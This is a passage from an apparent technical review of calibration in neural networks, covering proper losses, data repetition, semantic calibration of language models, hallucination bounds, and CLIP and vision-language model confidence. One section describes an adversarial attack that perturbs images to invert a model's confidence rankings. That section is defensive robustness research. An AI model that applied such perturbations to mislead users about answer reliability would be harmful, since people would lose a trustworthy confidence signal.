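Suppose a model gives each film review in a group a 0.70 probability of being positive, but only 60% of them are positive. Its expected cross-entropy on this group is 0.696. Changing every 0.70 to 0.60 lowers it to 0.673, without any new information about the reviews.

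Błasiok and colleagues, in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, prove the general rule for two classes. Let $f(x)$ be the predicted probability of label 1, and let $\ell$ be any strictly proper loss. The model is perfectly calibrated if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, f(x))] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, \kappa(f(x)))]$$

for every function $\kappa$ that replaces one prediction with another.

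The proof starts with all inputs that have the same prediction $v$. If the model is calibrated, a share $v$ of them have label 1, so a prediction of $v$ gives the lowest expected value of a proper loss. No $\kappa(v)$ can do better, and averaging over all $v$ gives the inequality. If the model is not calibrated, setting $\kappa(v)$ to the actual share of these inputs with label 1 lowers the expected loss wherever $v$ was wrong and changes nothing elsewhere, so the inequality fails.

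This condition is much weaker than having the lowest possible loss. A base-rate predictor meets it, because changing its single output would raise its loss. The condition is a form of local loss optimality, which means that no adjustment from a given family lowers the model's loss on new data.

Real networks are never perfectly calibrated, and they can't represent every possible $\kappa$. Błasiok and colleagues therefore also prove a quantitative version. It allows only smooth adjustments, in which the amount added to a prediction can't change faster than the prediction itself. If $\text{gap}$ is the largest reduction in expected squared error that such an adjustment can achieve, then

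$$\text{smCE}^2 \le \text{gap} \le 2\,\text{smCE}$$

where smCE is the smooth calibration error. For example, if every prediction is 0.1 too high, the smooth calibration error is 0.1, and subtracting 0.1 from every prediction reduces the squared error by 0.01, exactly the lower limit. If the best adjustment saves only 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

A similar result holds for cross-entropy, with adjustments to the logits instead of the probabilities. Temperature scaling is the most familiar such adjustment. If it noticeably lowers a network's loss on new data, the network wasn't locally optimal.

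### Whether training finds the easy improvements

Minimizing a proper loss doesn't guarantee calibration, even with unlimited data. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with a single attribute $x$ and two equally common classes. Class 0 is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and class 1 between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression fits a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps. The best curve gives about 0.79 at $x = 0.9$, where the true probability is 0.5, and about 0.83 at $x = 1.1$, where it is 1. Adjusting the output could reduce the loss, but logistic regression can't represent the adjustment.

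A deep network can represent many such adjustments with a few extra layers, and Błasiok and colleagues give reasons to expect training to find them. If adding a layer clearly lowered the loss, the developers of a leading model would already have added it. Gradient descent, the usual training method, may also find such simple changes by itself, though Błasiok and colleagues stress that this is speculation.

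The third reason is a proof about an idealized form of training, which minimizes squared error plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the network's complexity. If each adjustment adds at most 1 to the complexity, training will make any adjustment that reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda$, so the remaining gap is at most $\lambda$ and the smooth calibration error is at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Nobody knows whether ordinary training behaves like this.

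Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) tested the premise in *The Calibration Generalization Gap* by measuring expected calibration error (ECE) on the training data. ECE was close to zero for networks of many designs and sizes, even early in training, when the networks still misclassified many training examples. The authors acknowledge that this isn't true of every network and that they can't yet say exactly when it holds.

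### Fresh and repeated images

A network that is calibrated on its training data can still be miscalibrated on new data. Carrell and colleagues therefore split the error in two:

$$\text{test ECE} \le \text{training ECE} + |\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}|$$

Since the first term was close to zero, miscalibration on new images had to come from the difference between the two datasets.

To study that difference, they trained two small Vision Transformers (ViTs) to tell cars from trucks in CIFAR-5m, a set of several million synthetic images. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 produced the images, and another network labelled them. One ViT made 100 passes over the same 10,000 images, while the other saw a million different images once each, so both processed a million images in total.

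For roughly the first 1,000 training steps, the ViT trained on repeated images was well calibrated. Its ECE was below 5% on training and test images, although it misclassified more than 20% of the test images. It then became overconfident. By the end of training, its error and ECE on training images were near zero, and its test ECE was close to its test error. The ViT trained only on fresh images kept a test ECE of about 5% or less throughout.

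This comparison isolates the effect of repetition better than any comparison of published image networks, because the networks had the same design, type of image and amount of training. It shows that an image classifier can be well calibrated without pretraining, recalibration or any special loss. However, the images were synthetic and the main experiments had only two classes, though an appendix reports similar patterns with all ten.

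Carrell and colleagues also found that the difference between test and training ECE never exceeded the difference between test and training error. This held for ResNets, ViTs, MLP-Mixers and three older types of convolutional network. When a network has fitted its training set, training error and training ECE are both near zero, so the result implies only that test ECE doesn't exceed test error, which is true of any network that is overconfident throughout. The result is more informative early in training and for networks that see fresh data, where a small difference between training and test error predicts good calibration.

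*What You See is What You Get* (2022) proves a related result for two-class models. If a model behaves similarly on training and test data in a sufficiently strong statistical sense, its binned calibration error is also similar on both.

### How often language models see their data

Developers usually train base language models on so much text that most of it is used about once in training. Each training step therefore uses mostly new text, so an adjustment that lowers the training loss should also lower the loss on other new text.

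The premise is only approximately true. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) describes repeated data as increasingly hard to avoid in pretraining. But a few repetitions may do little harm. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports results for transformers trained repeatedly on fixed sets of web text. At a fixed model size, loss on held-out text was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while training loss kept falling. Larger models reached their lowest held-out loss in fewer passes. Text models can therefore overfit their loss much as Guo and colleagues' image networks did.

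Nakkiran and colleagues emphasize a different part of training practice in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Developers of language models stop training before the loss on held-out text rises, whereas developers of image classifiers care about the error rate and often continue while the loss gets worse. By this account, most language models end up locally optimal on new data, but image classifiers may not.

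However, Berta and colleagues found that a network can still be miscalibrated at the epoch with the lowest held-out loss. Choosing that epoch ensures only that the loss is no higher than at other epochs, while local optimality also requires that no adjustment to the chosen network would lower the loss. Training on mostly fresh data is therefore the stronger part of the explanation, because it directly rewards adjustments that lower the loss.

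### From tokens to meanings

Training on next tokens could explain why token probabilities are calibrated, but not why a model would be calibrated about the meaning of a whole answer. Nakkiran and colleagues extend the theory to semantic confidence, the share of a model's sampled answers that have the most common meaning. They prove that a language model's semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if a certain family of adjustments can't lower its loss. Each adjustment looks at the semantic confidence $c$ for a question and changes the probability $p(z)$ of every possible text $z$:

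$$\tilde{p}(z) \propto \begin{cases} p(z)\,e^{\tau(c)} & \text{if } z \text{ has the most common meaning} \\ p(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function $\tau$ sets how much to raise or lower the probability of the most common meaning at each level of confidence. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 0.70, a $\tau$ of about −0.44 lowers that confidence to 0.60 and reduces the model's loss.

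A model writes one token at a time, so it must begin this adjustment with its first token. In the earlier example about the capital of France, the model's semantic confidence was 0.90. If it is right on only 80% of such questions, it should lower "Paris" from 0.40 to about 0.36, "It's Paris" from 0.30 to 0.27 and "The capital of France is Paris" from 0.20 to 0.18. It must therefore lower the probability of starting with "It's" or "The", which requires some internal estimate of which answers will follow those openings.

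Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can easily predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. It need not know which answer is correct. The steps of their argument have different kinds of support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Semantic calibration is equivalent to local loss optimality for these adjustments | Proof |
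| A model that can predict its own answers can make the adjustments with little extra computation | Proof that a small circuit can do this, but not that training would find it |
| Pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused | Assumption, with a proof of a weaker result |
| Base models that can predict their own answers are semantically calibrated | Experiments |

The theory also requires local optimality on each kind of question separately. Otherwise, overconfidence on trivia could cancel underconfidence on arithmetic in the overall loss. The authors consider this plausible because the training text is very diverse and a model can easily tell trivia from arithmetic. They don't expect the whole vector of probabilities to be calibrated, because that would involve far more adjustments than a model could learn.

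### More than 650 evaluations

To test these predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with about 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The four datasets were TriviaQA, SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models), GSM8K (school mathematics) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics). Every prompt included five solved examples. For each question, they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and checked whether the most common answer was right.

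They asked for answers as a word or phrase, as a full sentence or, on the mathematics datasets, with step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Form of answer | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Word, phrase or sentence | Good in nearly all cases |
| Base | Step-by-step reasoning | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Word, phrase or sentence | Often poor, usually overconfident |
| Post-trained | Step-by-step reasoning | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on competition mathematics |

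The base models' calibration did not depend noticeably on their accuracy, and even those with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger base models were better calibrated, but they measured the probability a model assigned to an option letter, not its semantic confidence.

The study fixed the width of SmoothECE at 0.05, so a low score guarantees only that the distance from calibration is not much above 0.05. A model described as "well calibrated" could therefore still have errors of a few percentage points.

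Reasoning improves accuracy, but models can be underconfident after it because confidence comes from individual samples, while accuracy is measured on the most common answer. Suppose 35 of 50 samples reach the right answer and the other 15 make various mistakes. Confidence is 0.70, but the most common answer is right. If this happens on nearly every question, accuracy is close to 100%.

According to the theory, the model can't make the necessary adjustment because it doesn't know its final answer when it starts to reason. This explains why calibration can fail, but not whether the model will be overconfident or underconfident.

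A comparison of three related models tests the role of the loss. The first is the base model Mistral-7B, and the second adds instruction tuning, which uses cross-entropy, a proper loss. The third was then trained further with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses and doesn't have a proper loss. The third model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This supports the theory, although the comparison covers only one family of models. However, Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning harmed calibration, though they trained for three epochs on a small dataset, which can cause overfitting.

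Nakkiran and colleagues also tested directly whether models can predict their own answers. For each combination of five Qwen2.5 base models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) and the three forms of answer on GSM8K, they used LoRA to train a copy of the model to give the original's final answers without reasoning first. They then compared the copy's predictions with the original's distribution of answers on 2,000 held-out questions. The original's calibration error was low when the copy predicted well and high when it predicted badly.

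This test doesn't require knowing the right answers, so it could indicate miscalibration on unsolved questions. But the evidence comes from 15 points on one dataset. The poor predictions came from the five cases with step-by-step reasoning and from the smallest model's full sentences. Most of the correlation could therefore reflect some other difference between reasoning and answering directly.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) objects that the study by Nakkiran and colleagues covers only short answers that need a single step. The objection overlooks the study's mathematics experiments, but none of its four datasets requires a long scientific explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues expect different results on TruthfulQA, because its questions target misconceptions common in the training text. Kadavath and colleagues found their largest base models well calibrated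 on a multiple-choice version, so the effect of these misconceptions may depend on the question format.

### Why a calibrated language model still makes mistakes

A calibrated model can be wrong very often. If it has no information about someone's birthday, the calibrated response is to give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Any date it writes will almost always be wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into a general lower limit on errors. They compare writing text with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test statements are valid, and the other half are random errors. A language model can serve as a judge by accepting every statement whose probability is above a threshold. Its error rate in writing then satisfies

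$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times \text{misjudgement rate} - \frac{\text{number of valid statements}}{\text{number of errors}} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is a simple measure of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the training text.

Suppose the model can only guess about a fifth of the statements and judges the rest perfectly, so its misjudgement rate is 10%. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The error rate is therefore at least 19.5% minus $\delta$. A model with a 5% error rate would need a $\delta$ of at least 14.5 points, so it would have to be miscalibrated.

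Pretraining should keep $\delta$ small for the same reason that it should produce calibration. Suppose one multiplies the probability of every accepted statement by $s$ and rescales the total to 1. If $q$ is the model's total probability for these statements and $r$ is their actual share, the cross-entropy loss changes at $s = 1$ at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{ds} = q - r$$

The absolute value of this rate is $\delta$. Unless $\delta$ is zero, a slightly larger or smaller $s$ would lower the loss. The condition $\delta = 0$ is much weaker than a low ECE, because it concerns a single threshold.

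Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often base models make up arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of how many never appeared. Training on most text only once may help calibration, but it doesn't supply the missing facts.

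The result allows for language models that don't make things up. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be a very poor model of its training text. Post-training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure. However, Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade answers only as right or wrong. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so a guess with a confidence below 0.9 loses points on average.

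### Underconfident image models and differences between designs

Many developers train image models on softened labels. Local optimality would make a network trained this way calibrated for the softened labels and underconfident on the original ones. This could explain underconfident image models, which otherwise seem to contradict the theory because enlarging their logits would lower their loss on new images.

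Researchers could test whether label smoothing alone explains a network's underconfidence, and they wouldn't need to retrain the network. If it was trained with a smoothing strength of 0.1, they could replace a tenth of the test labels with random ones and measure its calibration again. If smoothing is the only cause, the network should be calibrated on the altered labels at every confidence level.

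*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) suggests that smoothing of this strength would not be the whole explanation. It gives these averages, in per cent, for image models before recalibration:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, tiny | 82.5 | 65.6 | −16.9 |
| ConvNeXt, large | 84.4 | 71.9 | −12.5 |
| EfficientNetV2, large | 85.8 | 77.3 | −8.5 |
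| ViT-B/32 | 75.9 | 69.6 | −6.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.0 | 75.5 | −5.5 |

Label smoothing with a strength of 0.1 would lower the average confidence of an otherwise calibrated model by about 8 points at these accuracies. Both ConvNeXts have an average confidence more than 8 points below their accuracy, so something else, such as mixup, would have to contribute. The two ViTs are underconfident here, while the ViT that Hekler and colleagues tested was overconfident, so a model's design doesn't determine whether it is overconfident or underconfident.

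Design may still affect the size of the calibration error, as Minderer and colleagues' comparison of BiT with ViTs suggests. The training explanation neither predicts this nor rules it out. Under Carrell and colleagues' rule, if a network's test error is 20 points above its training error, its ECE on training and test images can differ by anywhere from 0 to 20 points, so two designs can both fit the rule and still be calibrated very differently. To see how much design matters, researchers would need to train different designs on the same fresh images and measure the small calibration errors that remain.

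### Fine-tuned BERT

The results for fine-tuned BERT fit the explanation fairly well, because BERT was close to calibrated after a few passes over large datasets and clearly overconfident after more passes over small ones.

The explanation also covers a result that accounts based on pretraining have difficulty explaining. In Desai and Durrett's study, the smallest network, Decomposable Attention, had the lowest ECE on SNLI. It had fewer parameters than training examples, so it had little capacity to memorize them. Its training and test errors were probably close. If so, the theory predicts good calibration even without a pretrained transformer.

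These studies rarely report calibration on the training data, so they are only indirect evidence for the theory. The theory also explains little about distribution shift. A model that is locally optimal on questions from Quora may not be locally optimal on tweets, and BERT's calibration did get worse on tweets.

Some developers now train language models in ways closer to how older image classifiers were trained. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned models on worked reasoning and found that many passes over a small dataset gave better results than one pass over a larger one. Models finished 24% of their responses after one epoch, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. By standard measures, the models trained with many passes were overfitting. If developers choose such models for their benchmark results while the loss on new text rises, the theory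 gives no reason to expect good calibration, even though the training uses cross-entropy.

### Large errors on mathematics and other tasks

Several studies report large calibration errors in language models on mathematics, but most tested post-trained models, and results from those models don't contradict a theory about base models. Ma and colleagues' Qwen3-8B, for example, had been post-trained before their experiments. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) covers three sets of mathematics questions, and all five of its models are instruction-tuned, distilled from a reasoning model or reasoning models themselves.

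Mathematics itself doesn't seem to be the problem either, since Nakkiran and colleagues' base models were calibrated on it when they answered immediately.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) cites a broader evaluation that is harder to reconcile with the theory. In 2023, Liang and colleagues prompted language models to do many classification tasks and found them almost always miscalibrated and overconfident. Many language models of that period were base models, so post-training is unlikely to explain the whole result. The prompts may have differed too much from ordinary text, which would break the theory's assumption that test questions resemble the training data. The format of the questions may also have mattered, since Kadavath and colleagues found that it affected base models' calibration. Neither explanation has been tested on Liang and colleagues' results, which remain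 the strongest evidence against a simple rule that base models are calibrated.

### What text itself might explain

Language is often ambiguous, which could affect calibration in two ways. It could change the scores, because majority labels hide disagreement among annotators. It could also change training, because a model that has to predict many possible continuations can't reach a loss of zero on new text.

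Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared how disagreement among human labelers affects scores for language and image models. He tested ResNets on CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels per image, and BERT models on ChaosNLI. For each model he fitted one temperature to ordinary labels and another to the human votes, then used the Brier score to measure how close the resulting probabilities came to the votes. The temperature fitted to ordinary labels gave a worse score in every case, by an average of 0.079 on text and 0.003 on images.

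This suggests that ambiguity matters much more in text, but the two datasets aren't comparable. CIFAR-10H covers a whole test set of mostly clear pictures, while ChaosNLI contains only sentence pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The ordinary temperature also came from a separate validation set, so part of the difference may be due to distribution shift.

Dogah's own results support this. On the pairs from MNLI, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had an ECE of 24.1% against majority labels with the ordinary temperature and 4.1% with the temperature fitted to votes. The ordinary temperature therefore left the model far too confident even by the usual definition of calibration, which ignores disagreement. The models were right on only 50 to 53% of these pairs. On the pairs from SNLI alone, the average difference in Brier score was 0.049, still many times the difference for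 images.

As for training, ambiguity is neither necessary for good calibration nor enough to ensure it. Cars and trucks are rarely ambiguous, yet the ViT that saw each picture once was well calibrated. Text is full of uncertainty, yet repeated training eventually raised the loss on new text. The results for proper losses line up as follows:

| | Mostly fresh data | Many passes over the same data |
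|---|---|---|
| Images | ViT on synthetic cars and trucks: ECE of about 5% or less | Same design: test ECE close to test error |
| Text | Base language models: well calibrated when they answer directly | BERT on newsgroup posts: ECE of 11.6%; transformers on web text: rising loss on new text |

The table suggests that repetition matters more than the kind of data, but the text row compares different tasks and models. A better test would be to train the same language model on fresh and on repeated text, as Carrell and colleagues did with images, and measure semantic confidence in both cases.

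Label noise doesn't clearly explain the difference between language and image models either. If a network trains on each example once, random mistakes in the labels should make it less confident, because it can't predict them. If it trains on the examples often enough to memorize the mistakes, it can fit them with high confidence and become overconfident on new data. Both effects can occur with images or text.

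Text does not need human labels, because the correct next token is the one that follows in the passage. This probably affects calibration indirectly, because developers can collect enough text to use most examples only once. By contrast, people had to label ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, and developers of image classifiers reused them for many epochs.

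## 2024 to 2026: Models that take both images and text

With a model that takes both images and text, researchers can give one network the same question in either form, which isn't possible with separate image classifiers and language models.

### How CLIP computes its confidence

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures with captions. One part of it turns a picture into a vector and another part turns a text into a vector, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs together. To classify a photograph, a user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The logit of class $c$ is

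$$z_c = 100 \times \text{cosine similarity}(\text{photograph}, \text{phrase}_c)$$

and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose the similarities are 0.30 for "dog", 0.28 for "cat" and 0.27 for "horse". The logits are then 30, 28 and 27, and the confidence is 0.84. Without the factor of 100 it would be 0.34, so CLIP's calibration depends heavily on this one number, which acts as a temperature. Confidence also depends on which class names the user lists.

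Minderer and colleagues had found CLIP well calibrated without further training. Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, measured larger errors, especially for versions that had learned from fewer captioned pictures. These are expected calibration errors (ECE) in per cent, averaged over three datasets:

| Image network | Captioned pictures | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature from ImageNet | ECE, temperature from each dataset |
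|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 400 million | 6.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2 billion | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 400 million | 6.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 2 billion | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 15 million | 26.7 | 7.6 | 2.6 |

The ResNet differs from the others in design as well as data, so the table doesn't show which of the two caused its high ECE. The paper plots the best temperatures for two models, about 1.55 and 1.35. Both are above 1, which means the models were overconfident. The best temperature hardly changed with the wording of the phrases or between datasets with 10 and 1,000 classes. A developer can therefore fit it once on ImageNet and use it for classes that have no labelled pictures.

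Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, compared 83 CLIP models, 32 of them fine-tuned, with 127 other ImageNet classifiers. The CLIP models were not consistently better calibrated, and their calibration depended on the source of their training images. After temperature scaling on ImageNet, however, they stayed fairly well calibrated under distribution shift. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that, after temperature scaling, CLIP without fine-tuning was better calibrated than all other groups of models, including fine-tuned CLIP, on both familiar and shifted images. One possible reason is that CLIP without fine-tuning never trained on ImageNet's labels, so it has no special advantage on ImageNet that it could lose on other images.

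### Fine-tuning CLIP on some of the classes

Developers often fine-tune CLIP on a few labelled pictures per class. A method called CoOp leaves both networks fixed and replaces the words "a photo of a" with trainable vectors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, used 16 pictures per class from some of the classes in each of 11 datasets, then tested the model on those classes and on the remaining ones. Fine-tuned models tended to be underconfident on the classes they had trained on and overconfident on new ones. For CoOp, the average ECEs in per cent were:

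| Correction | Trained classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 13.84 |
| Temperature fitted on trained classes | 2.57 | 12.95 |
| Temperature fitted on new classes | 13.05 | 7.56 |
| Distance-aware calibration | 2.95 | 7.00 |

No single temperature suits both trained and new classes, because one group needs higher confidence and the other lower. For ProDA, another fine-tuning method, temperature scaling on ImageNet's trained classes lowered ECE on those classes from 4.8% to 1.9% but raised it on new classes from 1.6% to 3.9%. Raising the confidence of ConvNeXt and EVA to suit familiar images similarly worsened calibration on severely shifted ones.

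CoOp is an extreme case. The other six methods in the main comparison had average ECEs of 3.8% to 6.3% on new classes.

Wang and colleagues trace the overconfidence to the text vectors. After fine-tuning, the names of new classes lie further from the names of trained classes, and the further away a name is, the higher the model's confidence when it chooses that class. Their correction multiplies the logits by

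$$\gamma = e^{-(d_{\text{after}} - d_{\text{before}})}$$

where $d$ is the average distance from the chosen class's name to the five nearest trained names, before or after fine-tuning. If the distance grows from 0.5 to 0.8, the logits shrink by 26%. The method needs only the class names, not pictures of the new classes. It halved CoOp's ECE but made almost no difference to some other methods (4.36% to 4.32% for KgCoOp).

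### Confident answers that ignore the picture

Newer models write answers to questions about images. One of them, LLaVA, converts an image into vectors that a language model, Vicuna, receives before the question. Developers first train only the conversion, then fine-tune the language model too. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured the probability of the chosen option before and after this second stage on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. The larger LLaVA went from underconfident (average confidence 42%, accuracy 64%) to overconfident (average confidence 84%, accuracy 74%), but its ECE fell from 0.235 to 0.101. Fine-tuning can thus raise confidence and still improve calibration if the model starts out underconfident. Across the paper's datasets, ECE fell more often than it rose.

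These models can also answer without using the picture. Asked about the colour of a banana, a model may answer "yellow" because bananas usually are. If its confidence is 95% and 95% of the pictured bananas are yellow, it is well calibrated on these questions, even though it is just as confident when the banana is green.

In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) run each question through a model twice, once with the picture and once with a black rectangle in its place, and record the model's internal signals just before it answers. A small separate network learns to predict from these signals whether the answer will be right. When the answer is right, training also penalizes this network unless its confidence is higher by a set margin with the real picture than with the black rectangle. After training, the network needs only the run with the real picture.

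Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained their method on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs and tested it on about 30,500 questions, including some about medical images and financial charts. Across five models, it had an average ECE of 7.1% and an average AUC of 0.79. Both averages were better than those of seven other methods, though its ECE was the lowest for only three of the five models. The difference between the two runs isn't ideal for calibration, because a correct "yellow" deserves high confidence even if the model could have guessed it without seeing the picture. The researchers describe this difference as a signal of correctness, not a direct measure of whether the model used the picture.

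### Separate confidence for seeing and reasoning

A model can give a wrong answer because it misread a picture or because it reasoned badly about a picture it read correctly. Suppose a model reads a diagram correctly with a probability of 0.70 and then solves the problem with a probability of 0.95. If misread diagrams always lead to wrong answers, the model is right about 67% of the time. A model with the two probabilities swapped is right equally often. A confidence of 0.67 is calibrated for both models, but the user can't tell from it whether to supply a sharper picture or check the algebra.

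Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, train a model to state two confidences, $c_{\text{vis}}$ for its description of the picture and $c_{\text{reas}}$ for its reasoning. The confidence in the answer is their harmonic mean:

$$c = \frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}$$

The harmonic mean of 0.70 and 0.95 is 0.81, whereas multiplying them gives 0.67. The harmonic mean is always at least as large as the smaller number, but the chance of getting both steps right can't exceed the chance of getting the less likely one right. So if the combined score is calibrated, the two parts usually can't be literal probabilities.

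Training uses reinforcement learning on 12,000 visual reasoning problems. The reward has three parts: a point for a right answer, a squared penalty on the combined confidence, as in RLCR, and a squared penalty on the visual confidence. The third part needs a target, but the model's descriptions aren't labelled as right or wrong, so Xiao and colleagues estimate the model's certainty from two signals. They measure how much the token probabilities in the description change when they hide 80% of the picture, and how spread out those probabilities are with the whole picture. A description counts as certain if it depends strongly on the picture and its token probabilities are concentrated.

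They then rescale these estimates within each training batch, so that a typical description gets a target of about 0.5 whether most descriptions are right or wrong. This trains the model's visual confidence to rank descriptions rather than to match the share that are right.

For Qwen3-VL-4B, the averages over 13 benchmarks were:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.6 | 0.421 | 0.524 |
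| RLCR, one confidence | 70.4 | 0.167 | 0.694 |
| RLCR, two confidences | 70.1 | 0.164 | 0.682 |
| VL-Calibration | 72.7 | 0.098 | 0.763 |

Asking for two confidences by itself made almost no difference. The improvement came from the extra penalty on visual confidence and, to a lesser degree, from a change that penalizes visually uncertain words more heavily in poor responses.

The comparison with the original models is less reliable. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the ECE before training averages 0.401 over the 13 benchmarks (the paper's text gives 0.204), slightly more than the error rate of 0.390. Overconfidence alone can't make the ECE higher than the error rate, although the paper describes the problem as overconfidence. On CLEVR, a set of questions about simple shapes, this model got 9% of the answers wrong but had an ECE of 0.332.

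Xiao and colleagues also removed the pictures from one benchmark, DynaMath, which made its problems unanswerable. The original 4B model's average confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.70, and the RLCR model's fell from 0.94 to 0.53. The VL-Calibration model's fell from 0.83 to 0.22, so its confidence depended much more on having a picture.

### Whether confidence follows the reasoning

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested whether the stated confidence of these models depends on what they have just written. They used three kinds of test:

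- **Replacing text.** They swapped the description, reasoning or answer for a different version and compared the probabilities of the possible confidence scores. In the 4B model with VL-Calibration, a new description left these almost unchanged in 82–90% of cases, compared with about 40% in the original model.
- **Hiding text.** They blocked the model's access to its own response. Confidence fell modestly as they hid up to 75% of it, but rose again when they hid everything.
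- **Hesitation.** They looked for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck", which appeared in 57% of the VL-Calibration model's responses. Confidence showed no systematic fall after them.

A single error planted in an otherwise correct response lowered the 8B model's confidence by an average of only 8.4 points before VL-Calibration and 6.5 points after it. These averages cover errors in the description, reasoning and answer. Errors in the description had the least effect.

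There is good evidence that confidence changes little when the written response changes, but mixed evidence that VL-Calibration made this worse. In the first test, Yang and colleagues averaged the changes in the visual and reasoning scores. If a new description affected only the visual score, as the design intends, averaging would halve the measured change for the VL-Calibration model but not for the original model, which has only one score. The difference between the two models was also much smaller at 8 billion parameters, where confidence was almost unchanged in 70–79% of cases after VL-Calibration and 64–73% before.

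The results are consistent with both the low ECE and the test on missing pictures. A model can match its confidence to its accuracy just by judging how hard a problem looks, and VL-Calibration's confidence seems to depend much more on the picture itself than on the model's description of it. High visual confidence is therefore not a reliable sign that the model has checked its description.

### Changing the confidence but not the answer

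Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, changed images slightly, by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, to lower a model's confidence in right answers and raise it in wrong ones without changing the text of the answers. They tested seven confidence measures, including token probabilities and small networks that read internal signals, on four models and three datasets. The changes reduced the median AUC for each model and dataset from between 0.72 and 0.83 to at most 0.09, which means wrong answers almost always had higher confidence than right ones.

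To do this much damage, the attacker needs access to the model's weights and must know which answers are right. When the attacker did not know the right answers, the attack still lowered AUC below 0.5 for the two measures tested.

They conclude that confidence is a separate signal from the answer. They acknowledge that earlier attacks on image classifiers had already lowered confidence in right predictions and raised it in wrong ones without changing the predicted class, and they show that the same is possible in models that answer questions in words. The study measures ranking, not calibration, and doesn't show that confidence is uninformative on ordinary pictures.

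### The same problem as a picture and as text

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, gave 14 models the same problems in both forms, using a benchmark called IsoBench. A mathematical function appears as a plot or a formula, a network of nodes as a drawing or a table of numbers, and a chess game as a picture of the board or a list of moves. The models reasoned step by step and stated a confidence. The table gives results for seven of them, with the ratio of ECE to error rate added:

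| Model | Accuracy (%), image | Accuracy (%), text | ECE, image | ECE, text | ECE ÷ error, image | ECE ÷ error, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 79.5 | 89.7 | 0.037 | 0.081 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| o4-mini | 78.1 | 88.8 | 0.110 | 0.058 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| o1 | 69.0 | 87.2 | 0.265 | 0.109 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.2 | 85.9 | 0.216 | 0.131 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| InternVL3 78B | 54.1 | 76.8 | 0.412 | 0.198 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
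| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.7 | 78.2 | 0.431 | 0.200 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 49.2 | 44.2 | 0.389 | 0.470 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

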